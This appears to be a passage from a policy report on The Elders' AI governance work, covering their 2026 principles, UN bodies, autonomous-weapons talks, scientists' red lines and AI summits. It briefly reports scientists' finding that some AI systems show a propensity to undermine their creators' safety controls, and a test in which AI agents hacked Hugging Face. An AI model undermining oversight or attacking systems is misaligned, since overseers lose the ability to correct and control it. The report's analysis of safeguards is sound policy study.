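The programme The Elders began in 2026 goes somewhat further. They called the UN's role essential in a declaration issued with AI experts that March, and on their programme page they ask governments to "work towards a global norm-setting body". Such a body would write common standards but might not have inspectors, and The Elders do not specify whether states would have to obey it. The one treaty they single out is on autonomous weapons, and governments already have a draft to work from.

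On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, The Elders published their *AI Principles for Leaders*. In the preamble they accuse governments of failing to protect people and call on the United States and China to "take the lead in initiating the negotiation of international governance". The aim of the negotiations would be common safety standards. The principles cover:

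- **Humanity:** AI must serve people and must never threaten their rights or existence, or control them.
- **Safety:** Governments must protect their citizens from the risks of AI and cannot leave this to the companies.
- **Cooperation:** No country can manage the risks alone, so states need international agreements.
- **Trust:** Leaders must be honest about what AI can do, who stands to gain or lose, and what even its makers do not know.
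- **Accountability:** Governments must enforce existing laws, write the missing ones and break up excessive concentrations of power.
- **Independence:** Leaders should not depend on the AI industry for advice, infrastructure, campaign support or promises of jobs, or hand core state functions to systems they cannot examine.
- **Restraint:** People must remain responsible for the use of force, which rules out weapons that select their own targets and commercial AI that shapes targeting.
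- **Solidarity:** Everyone affected by AI should be able to take part in decisions about it.

Independence is the most distinctive of these. It concerns the conduct of politicians, whom the Elders know well, and a voter or journalist could check whether a minister takes advice or campaign support from an AI company. Humanity, another of these, comes closer than the Elders' earlier statements to addressing the fear that people could lose control of AI systems, but the Elders do not explain what a government should do about that risk.

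Any country could have started the process the Elders called for in 2023. Now they want the United States and China, the two countries with the most power over the outcome, to go first. This is sensible if no agreement can work without them, but it also allows either one to delay the whole process. Trump rejected international AI governance the day after the Elders made this call.

The Elders also wrote that the goal of cooperation "is not to slow progress", presumably to reassure governments that fear falling behind. This is defensible as a description of the goal, since medicine regulators also delay new drugs without aiming to. But cooperation would probably still cause some delay, because if an international standard has any force, some company will eventually fail a test and have to postpone a release.

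The timing was awkward because several chief executives of AI companies had called for slower development in the preceding week, as Finlay (2026) and co-author Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, noted in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*. The Elders' old partner FLI wanted governments to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. The Elders were therefore more cautious about calling for a slowdown than both FLI and some of the people they wanted to regulate.

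### What the UN has built

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the two bodies promised in the Compact. The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They review the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, but they may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a regular meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss that evidence and compare their approaches. Neither body can inspect a data centre, demand access to a model or penalise anyone. Both deal only with civilian AI, so their work excludes the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, which was one of the Elders' original reasons for wanting an agency.

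The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and Robinson took part. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the discussions on safety, reported that 170 countries attended and found some common ground, and that the panel presented its first assessment. They described a serious gap between the scientists and the diplomats, who work on separate tracks with "no structured way to talk to one another". They asked the UN to give the panel's findings a formal place in the process before the next meeting, in May 2027, and to pay for poorer countries to attend. They also wanted independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, which goes well beyond anything the Dialogue can require and is close to what an agency would do.

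Governments were more willing to discuss AI in September. The panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" on the day the Elders published their principles. The warning followed an OpenAI test that summer in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Guterres then asked for "responsible pacing" in a farewell speech to the Assembly, Aguirre reported, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

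Leaders of 22 countries and institutions also declared that humans must supervise AI and that UN members should set common rules for it. The signatories listed in El Pregonero's *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026) include the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. In 2023, the Elders had hoped that a group like this would go to the General Assembly for a treaty.

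There is little sign that the Elders caused any of this. They endorsed the panel and the Dialogue only after governments had agreed to them. OpenAI's leaders had suggested an AI agency similar to the IAEA about a week before the Elders did. Aguirre, whose institute has funded and campaigned with the Elders, described the September debate without mentioning them.

### The autonomous weapons negotiations

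The Elders played a more visible part in the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 23 September they co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN Human Rights Office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Santos spoke there. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that speakers urged states to open negotiations that November, at a conference of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. More than 70 states had already said they were willing to negotiate.

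They did not get the negotiations, because the convention's members decide by consensus and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

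The members agreed instead that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's president told AFP. The members will wait until the text is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the agreement a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

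Both descriptions are fair, because after more than ten years of discussion states have committed to writing a text, but any one of them can still stop it from becoming law. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions faced the same obstacle in the same convention, so they negotiated their own treaties outside it, concluded in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

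## Work with AI scientists and responses to the AI summits

Since 2024, several Elders have signed statements with AI researchers that make more detailed demands about dangerous AI systems than most of the group's own publications do. The Elders have said much less about government AI summits. Their only known response to one, in 2024, was that voluntary promises among a few countries are not enough.

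### How the scientists' dialogues work

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior AI scientists from China and the West try to agree on how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Bengio and Russell convened the first in October 2023 with two Chinese colleagues, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI labs, runs the series. It began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

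Diplomats call such meetings "track II", meaning the participants do not officially represent their governments. *International AI safety dialogues*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a guide for people who organise them. Because participants cannot commit their governments to anything, they can speak more freely than diplomats, but no government has to act on what they agree.

FAR.AI describes the procedure in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The scientists first discuss the technical and political questions among themselves and write down what they agree on, then present the text to people with more power. In Beijing in March 2024, they spent one day on the discussion and the next with senior Chinese officials and chief executives. A joint statement is good evidence that eminent scientists from rival countries can agree, but because the organisers choose whom to invite,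 it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

### The Venice meeting

The third dialogue took place in Venice in early September 2024, in a building owned by the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. At the previous meeting the scientists had proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, and they now wanted to work out how to enforce them. They discussed early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and agreed on a statement. On the second day policymakers and other experts, including Robinson, joined them. The scientists presented the statement, and the whole group discussed how governments might carry it out.

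Robinson also signed it. FAR.AI's report of the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, indicates that the scientists had developed the text before the former heads of state arrived, so she probably had little influence on the wording. She seems to have taken part as an individual. She was still chair of the Elders, but the organisers listed her as a former president, a former UN human rights commissioner and an adjunct professor of climate justice. The timeline in The Elders' *Annual Review 2024* (2025) includes the group's New York event that September but not Venice. She did not found or convene the series, and IDAIS's published lists of signatories include neither her nor any other Elder for the other three meetings, held near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

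IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) made three proposals, one of which was emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI accidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would register advanced models, report incidents to one another, draw up contingency plans and agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response. The body could later set common standards, and countries could refuse market access to those that did not comply.

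The second proposal was a safety assurance framework. Developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines. A model under the thresholds would need only limited testing, but if a model exceeded them, the company would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the company's claims, and governments could forbid further training or release until outside experts approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release, because systems can behave unexpectedly when they interact with people and with each other.

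The third was research into verification, so that governments could check what companies, and eventually other governments, say about their AI. Inspectors might use audit trails in software or mechanisms built into chips, and the methods would have to protect commercial and military secrets. The signatories wanted new international funds to pay for this, equal to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduced a version of the text with a target of one third. Because that would be an enormous sum, the vaguer wording may have been easier to sign.

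The plan is more practical than the UN treaty and agency the Elders had proposed in 2023. Governments could begin with national regulators, without first finishing a treaty, and add international powers as inspection methods improve. But nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable system, and the scientists acknowledged that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced AI. By signing, Robinson accepted a more cautious view than the one in the open letter with FLI she had signed seven months earlier.

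Gardels compared IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where Eastern and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. He credits those conferences with influencing the test ban treaty and the NPT. Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements to write their policies. Both men have an interest in the project's success, since Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting and Zhang is a convener. The scientists' access to the Chinese government is easier to confirm, because they met senior officials in Beijing and Shanghai. Robinson could give them introductions and publicity in the West, but she had left the Irish presidency 27 years earlier.

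### From red lines to a ban on superintelligence

In Beijing the scientists had recommended prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Unlike a general duty to be safe, a red line lets everyone know in advance what is forbidden, but it requires a precise definition and a test. The scientists reported in Shanghai in July 2025 that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety controls. Developers may therefore have crossed one of the lines within about sixteen months of the Beijing meeting, depending on how one defines deception. The scientists responded by asking for red lines that an international body could verify.

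Robinson and Santos signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, released on 22 September 2025 as leaders gathered at the UN. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, and cited the international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

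The organisers left governments to decide which uses and behaviours to ban. This probably brought in more supporters than the Beijing list would have, since a human rights lawyer and a computer scientist may want to ban quite different things. But it also postponed the hardest part of the work, and governments had not agreed on a set of bans by early December 2026.

On 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which Robinson signed. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Robinson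 warning that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". Hardin names no other Elder, but Richard Branson, a patron of the group, also signed.

Russell, another signatory, called this a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That is fair in that governments would lift the prohibition once developers had met its conditions. But in practice it could last indefinitely, because nobody has said who would decide that a scientific consensus exists, and the researchers at Venice did not think the science was close.

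Santos and Mukwege endorsed something similar in the Vatican declaration of July 2026. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes a three-day assembly of more than 200 people, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The participants asked governments and companies to make possible a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI. They also opposed letting AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and halt the process. This is more permissive than the Beijing red line, which would forbid such systems altogether. Clarke also reports that later that month, more than 1,300 AI developers and executives warned that they could be close to automating AI research.

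At least three Elders have signed statements in favour of slowing or prohibiting some AI development, while the group assured governments in September 2026 that the goal of cooperation "is not to slow progress". The two positions are compatible if "progress" means useful applications and the slowdown covers only the most powerful systems. But a minister could conclude from these statements either that the Elders favour a slowdown or that they don't.

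### The declaration of March 2026

Five Elders (Santos, Brundtland, Clark, Elbegdorj and Robinson) and eleven other people signed the declaration that opened the group's AI programme on 27 March 2026. Of the eleven, Bengio, Russell and Yi Zeng had signed IDAIS statements. Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman are known for research on the social and political effects of technology, and Alondra Nelson led the White House science office under President Biden. The others were the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Wendy Hall, the journalist Maria Ressa, the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake and Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy.

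The signatories probably met, perhaps in London, where the Elders are based. The declaration does not describe a meeting, but Austin called the declaration a "London Call". *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*, a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, also includes a photograph of leaders gathered with the Elders' team.

In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), the signatories named three areas that need urgent action:

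- **Peace and security:** Armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early, which already helps them break international law. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- **Rule of law and human rights:** Governments and companies use AI for mass surveillance and discrimination, and AI-driven misinformation makes people trust each other less.
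- **Environmental sustainability:** Data centres use more electricity than some entire countries and drain water reserves in areas with drought.

They also rejected three excuses for not regulating: that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They asked for a broader understanding of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects.

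This declaration has one sentence on catastrophic risk and none on loss of control. The signatories did not ask for thresholds, safety cases or red lines, all of which Robinson had endorsed elsewhere. A government could limit data centres' water use, pass a surveillance law and claim to have acted on two of the three areas without making a catastrophe any less likely. If "AI safety" covers every bad effect of AI, officials may also find it harder to say what a safety institute should work on first.

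There are good reasons to accept that drawback to some extent. Surveillance and water shortages already affect voters, so politicians have more reason to act on them than on a danger that scientists only predict. The wider alliance also makes it harder for companies to set the two groups of critics against each other. Bengio and Russell, who have spent years warning about loss of control, evidently thought the declaration worth signing. The Vatican declaration shows that Santos and Mukwege were still interested in catastrophic risk four months later.

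The March declaration works better as a founding document for a coalition than as a request to governments. Its breadth would be a problem in a negotiation, where each additional subject gives some country another reason to refuse.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have tried to reach agreement on AI outside the UN at four summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and backed an international scientific report on the risks. The first IDAIS meeting had taken place nearby the day before, and its participants hoped to inform the governments' talks. The Elders had called for a treaty in May 2023, but there seems to be no record of a statement from them about Bletchley.

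At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, scientists presented an interim version of the report, and 16 companies, one of them Chinese, made voluntary commitments to publish plans for managing severe risks. Robinson responded in a statement that The Elders published soon afterwards. She welcomed the collaboration, "particularly between the US and China", but argued that AI safety "cannot be left to voluntary agreements between corporations and a small number of nations". She wanted binding rules agreed by the whole world, and repeated The Elders' call for an international AI safety body.

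Her praise was a little generous, since China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign their statement. Her objection was sounder, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and countries outside the talks have no say in risks that would affect them too. She also praised two binding measures, the EU's AI Act and a California safety bill, SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed that September.

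France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and changed the subject from safety to "action", with an emphasis on investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote a scathing account of it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The organisers put discussion of the finished scientific report in a back room, and other groups had to present their work on security risks in nearby hotels. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

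The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final declaration. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Observers thought the Americans objected to its language on diversity and inclusion. The Elders do not seem to have commented on Paris either. The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) records that five of them attended the Munich Security Conference later that week, but its timeline omits the summit.

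The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the final declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported 86 signatory countries, and *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported 88. The signatories agreed on voluntary initiatives but made no concrete commitment to regulate, and critics found the text too generic to protect the public. Again there is no sign of a public response from the Elders, and their declaration five weeks later did not mention the summit.

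Robinson had asked for agreements that were both inclusive and binding. The New Delhi declaration was far more inclusive than the Bletchley declaration but no more binding, and it dealt less with extreme risks. A result like this is likely when every signatory can remove sentences it dislikes.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from the Paris summit that governments should stop trying to cover everything at one summit. He proposed separate, smaller forums on the security risks of the most advanced models, with technical experts closely involved. The American and British safety institutes could test models together and gradually bring in other countries. A state on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help them understand each other. He thought the United States would accept this approach more readily than broad regulation. Rival governments also share an interest in keeping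 powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, so they could start by cooperating on that.

Small forums are also quick. Companies made their promises in Seoul six months after Bletchley, whereas governments took about twelve and a half years to go from the first formal call for the International Criminal Court to a treaty in force. Voluntary efforts can help prepare for later laws. The Venice signatories, including Robinson, praised the first two summits, asked governments to keep holding them and based their safety framework partly on companies' existing commitments.

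Paris is also the best argument against relying on such forums, because a single host was able to push safety aside fifteen months after Bletchley. A treaty body with its own staff and mandate would be harder to redirect. Governments could reasonably use small groups to develop tests and a wider body to make them binding, which is close to what the Venice scientists proposed. The Elders now plan to work with AI summits and safety institutes as well as the UN, so they appear to accept that small forums are useful, even if they still want binding rules eventually.
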